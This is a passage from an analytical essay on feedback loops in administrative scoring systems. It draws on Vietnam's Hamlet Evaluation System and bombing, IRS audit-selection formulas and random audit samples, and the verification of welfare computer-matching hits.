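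| Primary school accessible | 88% | −16 points |

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Given the standard error, the effect on guerrilla squads could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. The estimate for attacks is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Scaling up from 4.4 points to 26 also assumes that each additional month of fire does as much harm as the one before.

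Members of the guerrilla squads were part-time fighters from the village itself, so the number of squads should not have risen if bombing had only moved insurgents from one district to another. Dell and Querubin think that grievances over civilian deaths are the most likely cause, since the economic effects were weaker and slower to appear. Interviews from the time support this explanation, but they cannot show how many people joined for that reason.

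### The loop and its strength

A hamlet with a lower grade drew more fire, which made it less secure. Advisers recorded the worse security in their answers for the next quarter, and the program used those answers to calculate the next grade. The comparison at the cutoffs between grades is evidence that lower grades drew more fire and that the fire reduced security. The step from security to the next grade was part of the system's design.

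American commanders expected the reverse, that heavy firepower would weaken the insurgents and deter villagers from helping them. If they had been right, the loop would have corrected itself, since bombing would have raised a hamlet's next score and reduced later bombing. Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya found that insurgent attacks fell in villages after Russian forces shelled them. A diagram of who uses which data therefore cannot show whether a loop grows or fades.

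A bombing strike may also have lowered a hamlet's next score directly, even if no villager joined the insurgents. The file description in the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969* includes a submodel called "Impact of Military Activity", which covered civilian casualties, damaged property and refugees, and fed into the hamlet's military grade. Including this harm made sense for a commander who wanted to know how people were living, but one who used the scores to choose where to bomb could have counted damage from the last strike as a reason for the next.

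The effect lasted surprisingly long. If a grade had mattered for only one quarter, the difference of 5.4 points would have averaged about 0.7 over eight quarters, but the measured average was 4.4. Dell and Querubin attribute the lasting effect to worse security, which lowered later scores.

Their figures suggest the score accounted for only part of it. A difference of 5.4 points is about 0.16 of a month per quarter, so the lower grade can have brought additional months of fire to at most about one hamlet in six. If every one of those hamlets then dropped a full grade, and the drop again added 5.4 points, the difference in the next quarter would be 0.16 × 5.4, or about 0.9 points. In the model of the inspection office, that corresponds to a *b* of about 0.16, and the effect would die out within a few rounds. Only falls of several grades at once would change this result much.

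Some of the gap may be statistical noise, as the average of 4.4 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. But planners also watched enemy movements and the safety of their own troops, so worse security could lead to strikes independently of the grade. They may also have kept returning to places already on their lists. If so, the score was only one part of a wider loop between bombing and insecurity, and removing it from the planners' papers would have slowed that loop but not stopped it.

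### How far the inference holds

Planners weighed several factors, so the comparison works only if the factors other than the score are alike on both sides of a line. Dell and Querubin checked about 40 earlier characteristics of the hamlets, and nearly all matched. The few differences, including one in the availability of food other than rice, may be due to chance. Records of enemy attacks going back to 1964 showed no difference.

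The comparison would also mislead if the grade had directed other resources. Dell and Querubin found no jump at the lines between grades in the following quarter's American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams. The only other programme they could find that used the grades of individual hamlets was a campaign to drive the Viet Cong out of D and E hamlets, which had ended before their data began. Security worsened mainly at the lines where bombing jumped, with no comparable effect at the C–D line, where bombing did not jump, so a hidden cause would have had to follow the same pattern.

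The results apply to places that planners bombed because of a marginal grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have attacked it whatever its grade, and the comparison does not cover such strikes. Four-fifths of the hamlets were near the A–B or B–C line, so there is little evidence about the least secure places. The study did not depend on bombing being accurate, because bombs that hit neighbouring hamlets instead would have made the difference between the two sides of a grade line smaller.

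Hamlets under Viet Cong control, about 3 per cent of the monthly records, have no scores because advisers could not collect answers there. If bombing pushed some hamlets into that category, they dropped out of the scored data just when they became least secure, and the estimates are probably too low.

Advisers supplied both the scores and many of the outcomes, so they might have reported less insurgent activity to show that bombing worked, or more to justify it. David Donovan, a former officer, wrote in a memoir that advisers collected the answers hastily and inflated them over time to show progress. However, scores tended to fall during these years. Dell and Querubin also used sources that the advisers did not write. Armed forces records show more American operations near heavily bombed hamlets later in the war. In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below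 a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the local police as less effective. South Vietnamese officials ran the system for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effects did not change detectably.

The same study also compares areas on either side of the boundary between Marine and Army command. The Marines used less firepower and put more effort into schools, clinics and work with local forces, and Viet Cong attacks were less common on their side. That fits the bombing results, but the two services differed in more than firepower.

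### What the redesign changed

In their history of the system, Dell and Querubin mention nobody who traced the loop during the war. The Army evaluated the system before planners had the revised scores, so its evaluation could not have traced the loop. The evaluation mainly covered whether different observers agreed and whether advisers felt pressure to show progress.

The loop would have been hard for people inside the system to see. If a planner ordered strikes near a hamlet rated D and it later fell to an E, the drop would have seemed to confirm the planner's judgment of the place. An adviser saw security get worse but did not know the hamlet's score before it was rounded to a letter, and had no similar hamlet with a better letter for comparison. Robert Komer, who directed the agency that ran the system, wrote in 1970 that it might have to be left to academics to exploit the system fully.

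The redesign fixed some problems with the old grades. Identical answers from two advisers now produced the same letter grade. Advisers also couldn't easily move a hamlet into a better grade, because the probabilities were secret and the arithmetic required one of the most powerful computers of the day. Dell and Querubin looked for hamlets bunched on the favourable side of the lines between grades and found none.

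However, the answers still came from the same advisers and Vietnamese officials. The system recorded strikes near populated areas, but the program didn't account for where bombs had fallen when it calculated the next grade. After the pilot, nobody withheld some hamlets' grades from planners. Withholding them would have provided a comparison group for as long as the system ran. The designers wanted the grade to describe hamlets more consistently, but a more consistent grade can sustain a feedback loop just as well as a vague one, and perhaps better if planners trust it more.

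### Records that make the test possible

Luck played a large part in this study. The Defense Department would probably have destroyed the data tapes if a lawsuit involving IBM had not put them under subpoena. According to the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) ASCII Rendered Files*, the department handed over 12 files in 1976. Another file, with about 1.3 million records, was in an old IBM character code, and archivists could not fully verify it until they converted it in 2022. The manuals stored with it did not match its layout. Archivists found the right manual, missing its last few pages, among another office's records.

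The designers had the program write the current questions, submodels and probabilities onto the master file each month, which stored the rules with the data. This practice is worth copying. But when the questions changed, staff had to realign the older records to match the new table, which makes it harder to establish which rules applied on a given date. The method of combining the submodels changed between 1970 and 1971.

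To let someone else run a threshold comparison on a deployed system, an agency needs to keep:

- each score before rounding, with the cutoffs that applied to it
- every version of the questions, weights and combining rules, with the dates when it was in force
- the date on which each score reached the people who acted on it
- what they then did, including the cases that they left alone
- later outcomes, with at least one independent measure among them.

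Storing these costs very little compared with a deliberate experiment such as the one in Kansas City, and nobody has to change a decision. But the method needs a cutoff that the people who supply the data cannot aim for, and at which nothing else changes. A simple comparison also needs more than 1,100 cases close to the cutoff on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise like the one in bombing, from 28 to 33.4 per cent. South Vietnam had enough hamlets for that, but a city agency that scores a few hundred cases a year would have to vary some of its decisions on purpose.

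## Keeping a random sample the model does not choose: tax audits

In the 1960s the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began auditing some tax returns picked at random. It built its audit score from the results and used the score to select most of its regular audits. The random audits gave the IRS something close to a group whose treatment did not depend on the score, which the designers of the hamlet score never set aside. The arrangement has survived in some form for about sixty years, long enough to show what a random audit sample protects and how easily an agency lets it shrink.

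### From two groups of returns to one score

In 1960 IRS employees still read individual returns by hand to find those worth auditing. When the agency got computers, it programmed them with the employees' rules of thumb, which flagged far more returns than auditors could handle. It then ranked returns by how many rules each one met. Hiniker explains in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS* that this ranking treated the rules as equally important and unrelated to each other, though they were neither.

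The replacement was a discriminant function, a method the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936. It sorts cases into two groups by a weighted sum of measurements. To find the weights, the IRS needed returns whose correct tax it knew. It got these from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which audited a random sample of individual returns in depth every three years.

Analysts divided the audited returns into classes by income and type of business and built a separate formula for each class. Within each class, they formed a high-change group, whose audits had added a lot of tax, and a low-change group, whose audits had changed little or nothing. They left out returns with a moderate increase because their scores would fall in between. They also left out people who had substantially overpaid because they shared no traits that a formula could use. Managers later found it politically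 unacceptable to ignore overpayers, so the agency began to group returns by the size of the change in either direction. Hiniker expected this to make the formula somewhat less efficient.

The next step was to turn each line of the tax form into a measure of suspicion. Analysts cut the range of reported amounts into about ten zones and compared how often each group fell into each zone. Dividing one share by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Hiniker illustrates this with invented figures for a single line:

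| Amount reported | High-change group | Low-change group | Likelihood ratio | Points at a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $101–200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $251–300 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $376–450 | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Over $450 | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

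An amount of $210 is two and a half times as common in the high-change group, so it counts towards an audit, while $400 counts against one.

Adding up the ratios for every line would give a usable score, but related lines would count the same information twice. The discriminant function corrects for this by giving each line a weight. Analysts then dropped the least useful lines one at a time until dropping another would have hurt the formula, which usually left 10 to 15 lines. Since the ratios and weights were known in advance, the computer only had to look up the points for each line in a table like the last column above and add them.

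Most returns were easy to recognise as unpromising, and their number dominated the first formula. Analysts therefore used that formula to discard roughly the lowest-scoring half of the returns and fitted a second formula to the rest. This improved the ranking among the highest scores by 10 to 15 per cent. In practice the IRS used only the second formula, because adding the first did not change the order at the top.

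The IRS began using the score in 1969, according to *Tax Administration* (1996), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hiniker dates its full use to 1971. People still helped choose which returns to audit. GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects Individual Income Tax Returns for Audit* (1976) found that about 70 per cent of the audits in district offices came from a computer score followed by manual screening.

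### Why the IRS did not train the score on ordinary audits

The score had picked many of the returns in ordinary audits, so a formula built on those audits would have suffered from selective observation. They would have been a much cheaper source of data, because the IRS had to pay for them anyway, and it carried out about 1.1 million audits of individuals in fiscal 1986. When GAO raised the option in 1996, IRS officials answered that they could not update the formulas with ordinary audit results because the returns were not chosen at random.

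Hiniker's table can show what would go wrong if, to take an extreme case, the agency audited only returns reporting $225 or less on this line. Those zones hold 55 per cent of the high-change group and 29 per cent of the low-change group. Among the audited returns, the $101–200 zone would make up 25 ÷ 55, or 45 per cent, of the high-change group and 15 ÷ 29, or 52 per cent, of the low-change group. Its likelihood ratio would drop from 1.67 to 0.88, so an amount that used to suggest unpaid tax would slightly suggest honesty. Amounts above $225 would have no ratio, because no returns reporting them would be audited.

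The next formula would direct auditors away from some of the returns that the last one had rightly picked. In the urn model of patrols, the selected records reinforce the earlier choice, but here they remove the reason for it. A real score combines many lines, so a cutoff on the total would distort each line less than in this example.

The random audits avoided the problem because a return's score did not affect whether it entered the sample. This broke the loop's third link, since results from audits selected using the score were not used to train it. The agency was less careful about the results it used to evaluate the score.

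### What the no-change rate leaves out

Before adopting the formula, the IRS tested it against three older methods: the programmed rules, the ranking by number of rules met, and manual review. It took 13,000 unreviewed returns from an earlier year and had each method pick the 10 per cent most worth auditing. Auditors then examined every return that any method had picked. The formula was the best at finding returns with large tax changes, although Hiniker does not give the margin.

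The comparison was fair because every method had the same returns to choose from and the same quota. But together the four methods could have picked at most 5,200 returns. Auditors never examined the other 7,800 or more, so the test ranked the methods but did not show how much unpaid tax all four had missed.

Once the score was in service, the usual evidence for it was the no-change rate, the share of audits that ended without a change. The IRS told GAO that the score had reduced this rate from over 46 per cent in 1969 to about 15 per cent in 1992. The improvement may well be real, but the 15 per cent covered all audits by district offices, not just those chosen by score. It included audits of people who had filed no return and of people claiming refunds, which often have very low no-change rates. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) looked at face-to-face audits of returns received from 1992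 to 1994 and found that 26 per cent of those chosen by score ended without a change.

Audits that began with a referral, for instance from a state tax agency, also did better by this measure than audits chosen by score. Their no-change rate was 16 per cent, and auditors recommended about $10,100 in extra tax on average, compared with $2,900 for audits chosen by score. District offices were supposed to use such sources only when they looked more promising than the score, so better results would be expected if the policy worked. The overall no-change rate can therefore fall because the mix of audits has changed.

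Even a correctly calculated no-change rate covers only the returns that the agency audited. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 returns, audits the 100 with the highest scores and finds that 85 of them owe more. The no-change rate is 15 per cent, and it would be the same whether 50 or 3,000 of the other 9,900 taxpayers had underpaid. Auditing a random sample of 400 of those 9,900 would distinguish the two cases, because auditors would find about two underpayers in the first and about 120 in the second.

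The no-change rate can fall because an agency's score has improved, but also because cheating has become so common that auditors find it wherever they look. Relying on the rate alone would be circular validation, but the random audits let the IRS tell the two cases apart.

### The cost of the 1994 round

Random audits are expensive because auditors examine returns in detail and many of the taxpayers owe nothing more. The round planned for tax year 1994 would have been the largest ever, covering 152,534 returns, 92,185 from individuals and the rest from small corporations and partnerships. It would have given the IRS reliable local as well as national estimates.

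GAO calculated from IRS figures that the audits would cost $558 million in staff time. The opportunity cost was $1,452 million, the additional revenue the same auditors would have brought in by working on returns chosen as likely to owe more tax. The two costs total about $13,000 per return.

Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers pressed the IRS to cancel the round because of its cost and the burden on the people in the sample. On 23 October 1995 the agency postponed it indefinitely and gave its budget as the reason. Officials told GAO that the round was unlikely to take place as planned.

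The objectors had a point about the size of the full round. In the early 1990s, the IRS recommended roughly $600 million a year in extra tax from individuals after face-to-face audits chosen by score. If it had relied on the new data for ten years, a better formula would have had to raise that amount by a third to repay the full $2 billion. This comparison is rough because it omits audits of companies, but a gain that large from updating a formula seems unlikely. A stronger case for the full round was that it would also have measured how much tax Americans failed to pay, which the IRS put at more than $127 billion for 1992, and tested a plan to group audits by industry.

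### Cheaper designs

GAO asked IRS statisticians how small the sample could be and still be useful. They worked out several designs:

| Design | Returns | Staff cost | Opportunity cost | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 152,534 | $558m | $1,452m | None |
| Accept less precise estimates | 92,423 | $309m | $805m | Local estimates |
| Businesses only | 58,377 | $280m | $727m | Individuals without a business |
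| Skip audits of returns that look correct | 58,297 | $184m | $479m | Errors that reviewers overlook |
| Sole proprietors and corporations only | 33,388 | $153m | $397m | Partnerships and individuals without a business |

The design that skips correct-looking returns is the most useful model for other agencies. The sample is still random, but experienced reviewers read each return first and set aside those that an audit would probably not change. This saves most of the money. The risk is that reviewers then rely on their own beliefs to decide which cases are clean, which makes observation selective again.

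The design therefore called for auditors to check a random 2 per cent of the returns that reviewers set aside. Each checked return represents 50, so finding $1,000 of unpaid tax in one raises the estimate by $50,000. The sample sizes suggest that reviewers would have set aside about 35,000 returns, of which auditors would have checked about 700. If 5 per cent of the returns set aside were wrong, the checks would probably put the figure between 3.4 and 6.6 per cent. That is precise enough to show whether the reviewers can be trusted overall. But if the checks were divided among ten classes of taxpayer, each class would have about 70 checks and three or four errors, too few to show which kind of return the reviewers misread.

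GAO also suggested spreading the audits over a repeating three-year cycle. The IRS could audit 16,363 individuals with lower incomes and no business in the first year, 14,508 with higher incomes in the second, and 18,267 with a business or farm in the third. After the first cycle, one part of the data would always be new. A smaller option was a brief national round of audits to spot problems, with follow-up audits limited to those problems. Officials doubted that this would produce enough data to update the score.

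All of these designs needed samples large enough to update the scoring formula, for which the IRS wanted at least 500 returns worth auditing in each class. If one return in eight is worth auditing, a random sample has to include 4,000 returns to find 500. Ordinary audits reach that number far sooner, which makes them a tempting substitute.

### The National Research Program

The next random audits of individuals covered tax year 2001. Until then, the newest data came from 1988 returns. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) reported that the agency's information on who was likely to underpay had become so old that a large and growing number of ordinary audits went to people who had complied.

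The IRS designed the new National Research Program to burden taxpayers less. It drew about 47,000 returns at random. Before contacting anyone, staff collected available records, such as earlier returns, reports from employers and banks, and property listings. Reviewers then identified the items they could not verify. Some taxpayers would hear nothing, a few would get a letter about one or two items, and the rest would have a face-to-face audit limited mainly to the unverified items.

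The IRS had evidence from a test that reviewers miss errors. When 22 newly trained reviewers read 44 returns on which earlier audits had found errors, they spotted the problem items about three-quarters of the time. The programme therefore included 1,683 line-by-line audits as a check on the reviewers, split equally among returns they had accepted without an audit, returns they had marked for a letter, and returns they had marked for a face-to-face audit. This check is larger and more even than the 2 per cent in GAO's design. The line-by-line audits can also show whether the limited audits missed errors on lines that nobody had questioned.

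Even the planners of the random sample had relied on old data, using results from 1988 to estimate how many face-to-face audits they would need. By 2003 they expected about 39,000, more than they had first estimated, partly because the 1988 results had misled them and partly because they had changed the instructions to reviewers.

### Letting a model shape the sample

From tax year 2006, the IRS drew a smaller sample each year and combined three years of results, much as GAO had suggested. The sample then shrank again, which the agency put down to declining resources. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the approximate sizes:

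| Tax year | Returns in the sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Random within groups |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half guided by AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Guided by AI |
| 2021 | 4,000 | Guided by AI |

The AI-guided method draws two samples. For the first, a broad sample of 1,500 returns, a model groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error. The IRS then picks at random within each group, and every return has some chance of selection. For the second, a targeted sample of 2,500, the IRS picks from the remaining returns those more likely to have a large tax change.

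An agency can use a model to help select returns for audit and still get an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, provided that every return has a known chance above zero of being selected. Suppose a model marks 100,000 of a million returns as unusual, and the agency audits 500 of these and 500 of the other 900,000, chosen at random within each group. Auditors find errors in 200 of the unusual returns and 50 of the others. The raw error rate is 25 per cent, but weighting each group by its share of all returns gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10, or 13 per cent. This estimate is unbiased even if the model was wrong about which returns were unusual, though a poor model makes it less precise.

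The targeted sample does not have this protection. A model selects the returns, so those it wrongly classes as low-risk are unlikely to be audited and used to correct it. If analysts trained the next model on these results as though the sample were random, they would bring back the problem that officials had avoided in 1996. The part of the programme that works as a random sample has shrunk from 45,000 returns to 1,500. If 10 per cent of all returns contained a serious error, a simple random sample of 45,000 would measure that share to within 0.3 percentage points, and one of 1,500 to within 1.5.

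Estimates for smaller groups lose more precision. The programme used to include over 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. Under the old rule, the IRS needed 500 returns worth auditing in each of ten classes, or 5,000 in total. That is more than the whole 2021 sample, so the IRS would have to pool several years of returns to meet that rule.

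To fill the gap, the agency is exploring ways to combine the random results with those of ordinary audits. That could work for groups of returns where the IRS knows each return's chance of an audit. It would be risky elsewhere, because experienced staff review the high-scoring returns and accept some as filed, and nobody can quantify those judgments afterwards. The IRS could test the approach by training one model on the random audits alone and another on both kinds, then comparing how well they predict the results of a new set of random audits.

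In tax year 2019 the IRS drew equal samples by the old and new methods, which allowed a good comparison. But it stopped using the old method before the results were complete, and in 2024 GAO found no written plan for evaluating the new one. Officials intended to compare no-change rates and average tax adjustments. These are odd criteria for a measuring sample, which, once weighted, should contain errors only as often as the population does. The targeted sample will score very well on both because the IRS chose it to find large changes. It would be better to check whether the broad sample and the old method give the same estimate of unpaid tax, and how wide the margins of error are.

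### Fewer audits to learn from

Ordinary audits, which were proposed as a supplement, have also become scarcer. IRS officials warned in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the staff cuts of 2025 would mean fewer audits and so less data on their results. With less data, the agency might not be able to train new models reliably, or to retrain old ones when a tax law changes and people respond to it. The officials were talking about audits in general, not the random sample. One official thought a model for ranking returns might never be used because nobody would be left to do the audits.

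The research division, which designs the random sample, lost 63 employees who had spent all or part of their time on AI. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as thousands of auditors and other staff left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

Total revenue does not show whether evasion is growing. Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*), but that figure is not adjusted for inflation, and rising incomes bring in more tax even if more people cheat. Meanwhile, the IRS has kept adding models. It had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, and by September 2026 it was using AI for hundreds of purposes, some of which it had not yet assessed for risk (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

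An agency in this position will be tempted to cut the random audits first, since they bring in the least money per hour. The harm from cutting them takes years to appear. The formulas based on 1988 returns stayed in use through the 1990s, and officials had not expected them to become less effective until about 1998.

### What random selection cannot fix

Even when returns are chosen at random, examiners can miss unpaid tax. The IRS adjusts its random audit results for differences in skill and experience between examiners, which nearly doubles its estimate of the tax that individuals fail to report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. In a pilot with very high-income taxpayers, specialists in wealthy people's returns generally identified different possible problems from those the programme's usual examiners found. A model trained on random audits learns what examiners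 can detect, so if they regularly overlook money held offshore, the model will miss it too, however large the sample.

Random data do not correct a badly chosen target either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race. They inferred race from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against records of self-reported race. Much of the gap arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit.

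To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues trained two models on the same random audits of people claiming the credit. One predicted all underpaid tax, and the other predicted only overclaims of certain refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. They also worked out whom a perfectly informed agency would audit under each target. Every case assumes that the agency audits about 1.45 per cent of claimants, as it did for tax year 2014.

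| How the agency chooses | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Model predicting all underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect knowledge of all underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The change of target reversed the disparity. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and these errors led to overclaimed credits. The largest amounts of hidden business income were more common among other claimants, and a model that targets only credits gives that income little weight. The actual audit rates closely resemble those of the credit model, and government documents describe the main program for selecting these audits as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. Because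 the IRS keeps its algorithms secret, this evidence is strong but circumstantial.

The credit model produced a wider disparity than perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would have, so its errors fell more heavily on Black claimants. One possible cause is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims for children more often lack information about the father when the claimant is Black.

The credit target leads to cheaper audits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, while auditing any other claimant, mostly by post, costs about $23. Switching the target to total underpaid tax would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent and the average cost about tenfold. The average underpaid tax per audit would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200, far more than the added cost, but the same staff could carry out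 far fewer audits. Officials have to choose between the targets, and the random audits let outsiders calculate the consequences.

The no-change rate used to judge audits of these credits may also affect which returns the IRS chooses. Most of these audits are letters asking for documents, and if the taxpayer never replies, the IRS withholds the credit and records a change. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that between 25 and 36 per cent of the audits chosen by the main selection program closed this way in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. These cases lower the no-change rate, and the IRS uses past results to plan how many audits of each type to carry out.

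Suppose there are two types of return, with 100 audits of each:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply, recorded as a change | 40 | 10 |
| Reply, and the audit changes the tax | 48 | 75 |
| Reply, and no change | 12 | 15 |
| No-change rate, all audits | 12% | 15% |
| No-change rate, replies only | 20% | 17% |

A planner who wants a low no-change rate would choose more returns of type A, even though people of that type who reply are more often right. The new audits would produce more non-replies, which would lower the rate again. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so this loop could also widen the racial gap.

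Nobody has documented that this loop operates. Planners use the earlier results, but GAO did not show that their plans had shifted towards people who fail to reply. Officials said that in recent years they had planned mainly to maximise the revenue protected, and that past research did not suggest many of the taxpayers who did not reply were entitled to the credit. But a credit withheld for lack of a reply presumably counts as revenue protected, so that goal may also favour auditing people who do not reply. GAO recommended excluding audits that end without a reply from the no-change rate, and the IRS agreed.

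## Verifying a computer match before acting on it: welfare records

Welfare agencies usually compared their rolls with payrolls by Social Security number. They called each person who appeared on both lists a "hit". A hit did not show that anyone had cheated, because a clerk might have mistyped the number or the job might have ended before the benefit began. The recipient might also have declared the wages, since people with low earnings could still qualify for some welfare.

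Agencies often announced results before caseworkers had checked the hits. Their early figures are hard to interpret because some are counts of hits, some are counts of wrong payments, and others are the savings officials expected.

### What became of the hits

Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, announced Project Match, the first large federal computer match, in November 1977. His department compared federal payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families, in 18 states and a few other places. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied technology for Congress, described the project in a 1986 report.

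The department had first tried the method on its own 6,000 employees in Washington. According to the magazine Time, the pilot produced 216 hits:

| Result of the inquiry | Cases | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled to welfare | 77 | 36% |
| Entitled, but paid too much | 39 | 18% |
| Neither | 100 | 46% |

The agency was paying the wrong amount in 116 of the 216 hits, so reporting all 216 as wrong payments would have overstated the problem by 86 per cent. The number of frauds must have been lower still, unless all 116 people had meant to deceive. If half of the 116 cases came from honest mistakes or caseworkers' errors, 58 would be frauds, about a quarter of the hits.

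Reviews of the national match had confirmed an even smaller share of cases. Lange (1979), in *Fraud and Abuse in Government Benefit Programs*, a study for the Justice Department, reported 33,000 matches, of which states were still reviewing 18,000. States had found nearly 2,000 overpayments and nearly 1,900 ineligible people. Together these made up at most about 12 per cent of the matches, since some cases may have belonged to both groups. Prosecutors had obtained 15 indictments, all in the District of Columbia. The number of wrong payments found probably rose as the reviews continued, but at the pilot's rate, the 18,000 cases would have contained about 9,700 wrong payments.

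An official in the department's inspector general's office told Lange that the project had saved $17.9 million and cost about $2 million. About $6 million of the savings came from other benefits for which people turned out to be ineligible. The remaining $11.9 million is roughly $3,000 for each overpaid or ineligible case. AFDC then cost about $1,000 a year per recipient, so $3,000 was about a year's benefits for a family of three. The estimate therefore probably included future payments the agency expected to avoid, as well as money it could reclaim.

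Agencies often recovered much less than the overpayments they identified. When the Labor Department matched records with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, it found 21 cases with $35,000 in overpayments. According to OTA, the department spent $17,200 on the match and recovered $2,500, from two of the cases.

In OTA's survey, the share of hits that agencies could confirm ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. For most matches, agencies could not supply this figure.

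| Whom the agency was looking for | Hits | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department staff drawing unemployment benefits | 98 | about 10% |
| Federal employees and pensioners wrongly drawing veterans' compensation | 5,166 | about 23% |
| Current and former federal employees behind on student loans | 46,860 | 100% |

Education Department officials supplied the 100 per cent figure. They are very unlikely to have checked nearly 47,000 people against anything other than the two lists they started with.

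### Savings as a reason for more matching

Project Match used the same rule for each new match, regardless of how earlier hits had turned out, so a feedback loop could form only through the officials who decided whether to run another match.

Suppose a match flags 100 families who each receive $250 a month, and 40 of them are not entitled to the money. If the agency stops all 100 payments and counts a year of each as savings, it reports $300,000. If it investigates first and stops only the 40, it reports $120,000 and has to pay the investigators. Skipping the investigation therefore makes the match look more successful. If officials use the larger figure to justify the next match, the benefits wrongly taken from 60 families count as a reason to repeat it.

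Parts of this happened. Lange found that the department considered Project Match a success that justified more matches, and planned to run some of them every three or six months, while states were still reviewing most of the first project's hits. A presidential commission on government costs later claimed that better information, including matching, could bring in $15.9 billion over three years. Congress put some of the commission's recommendations into a 1984 law that required states to set up systems for checking incomes.

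The best-known wrongful terminations came from a match in Massachusetts in 1982. The state compared its welfare roll with bank records and found about 600 people whose accounts seemed to exceed the limit. It sent termination notices to about 160 of them, but more than 110 of those notices were based on mistaken information. Some Social Security numbers were wrong, and some accounts held money in trust for a burial. The errors are well documented, but OTA does not report that the state counted the terminations as savings or used them to defend matching.

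Other evidence suggests a feedback loop that restrained matching rather than expanding it. For *Computer-Aided Techniques against Public Assistance Fraud*, Fischel and Siegel (1979) collected information from 19 states and visited six of them. They found that managers were reluctant to spend much on matching because nobody had shown that it paid. Without money for staff to follow up the hits, matching kept producing weak results, which discouraged further spending. They called this a "Catch-22".

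OTA estimated that federal matching nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Savings claims were only one possible cause. Of the 37 agency units that told OTA they took part in matching, 16 said that legislation required or authorised their matches. GAO's testimony to Congress, *Computer Matching*, also cited better technology and general concern about waste. Officials used untested savings figures to promote matching, which is circular validation. Nobody has shown that false hits inflated those figures enough to change a decision.

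Selective observation is easier to see in the record. Agencies mostly matched welfare recipients and federal employees, although the presidential commission thought matching could also catch fraud in government contracts. In 1978 the health department's inspector general estimated that the department lost between $5.5 billion and $6.5 billion a year, of which fraud by clients accounted for 3 per cent. The rest came from bad management and misuse of programmes, which matching clients' records was unlikely to reveal.

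### Kusserow and Shattuck

In 1984 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a society of computer scientists, published a debate titled *Computer matching*. Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, defended the practice. John Shattuck argued against it, as he had for the American Civil Liberties Union.

Kusserow argued for matching because government pays out so much money that staff cannot check every file by hand. GAO's *Computer Matching To Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs* (1982) had made the same point, calling matching a systematic and efficient way to find payments that might be wrong. Kusserow's office had compared Social Security payments with Medicare's records of deaths, and by 1983 it had recovered about $7.5 million. He expected the total savings to reach $25.2 million. Death records are a favourable case for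 matching, though, because a dead person cannot be entitled to a pension, whereas a person with a job may well be entitled to some welfare.

Better evidence for wage matching came from a 1985 study by David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, which OTA summarised. They estimated yearly costs and benefits at four sites:

| Site | Costs | Benefits | Benefits per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer County, New Jersey | $786,821 | $932,958 | $1.19 |
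| Camden County, New Jersey | $753,662 | $1,452,367 | $1.93 |
| San Joaquin County, California | $308,128 | $762,355 | $2.47 |
| New Hampshire | $264,856 | $707,316 | $2.67 |

Greenberg and Wolf left out any deterrent effect, which makes their estimates cautious. But they also counted future overpayments that the match prevented, and that amount depends on a guess about how long each one would have lasted. Stopping an overpayment of $200 a month saves $600 if the next routine review would have caught it three months later, but $4,800 if nobody would have noticed for two years. Greenberg and Wolf also picked sites where matching worked well and there were enough staff to follow up the hits. The study therefore supports matching with verification but offers little support for acting on raw hits.

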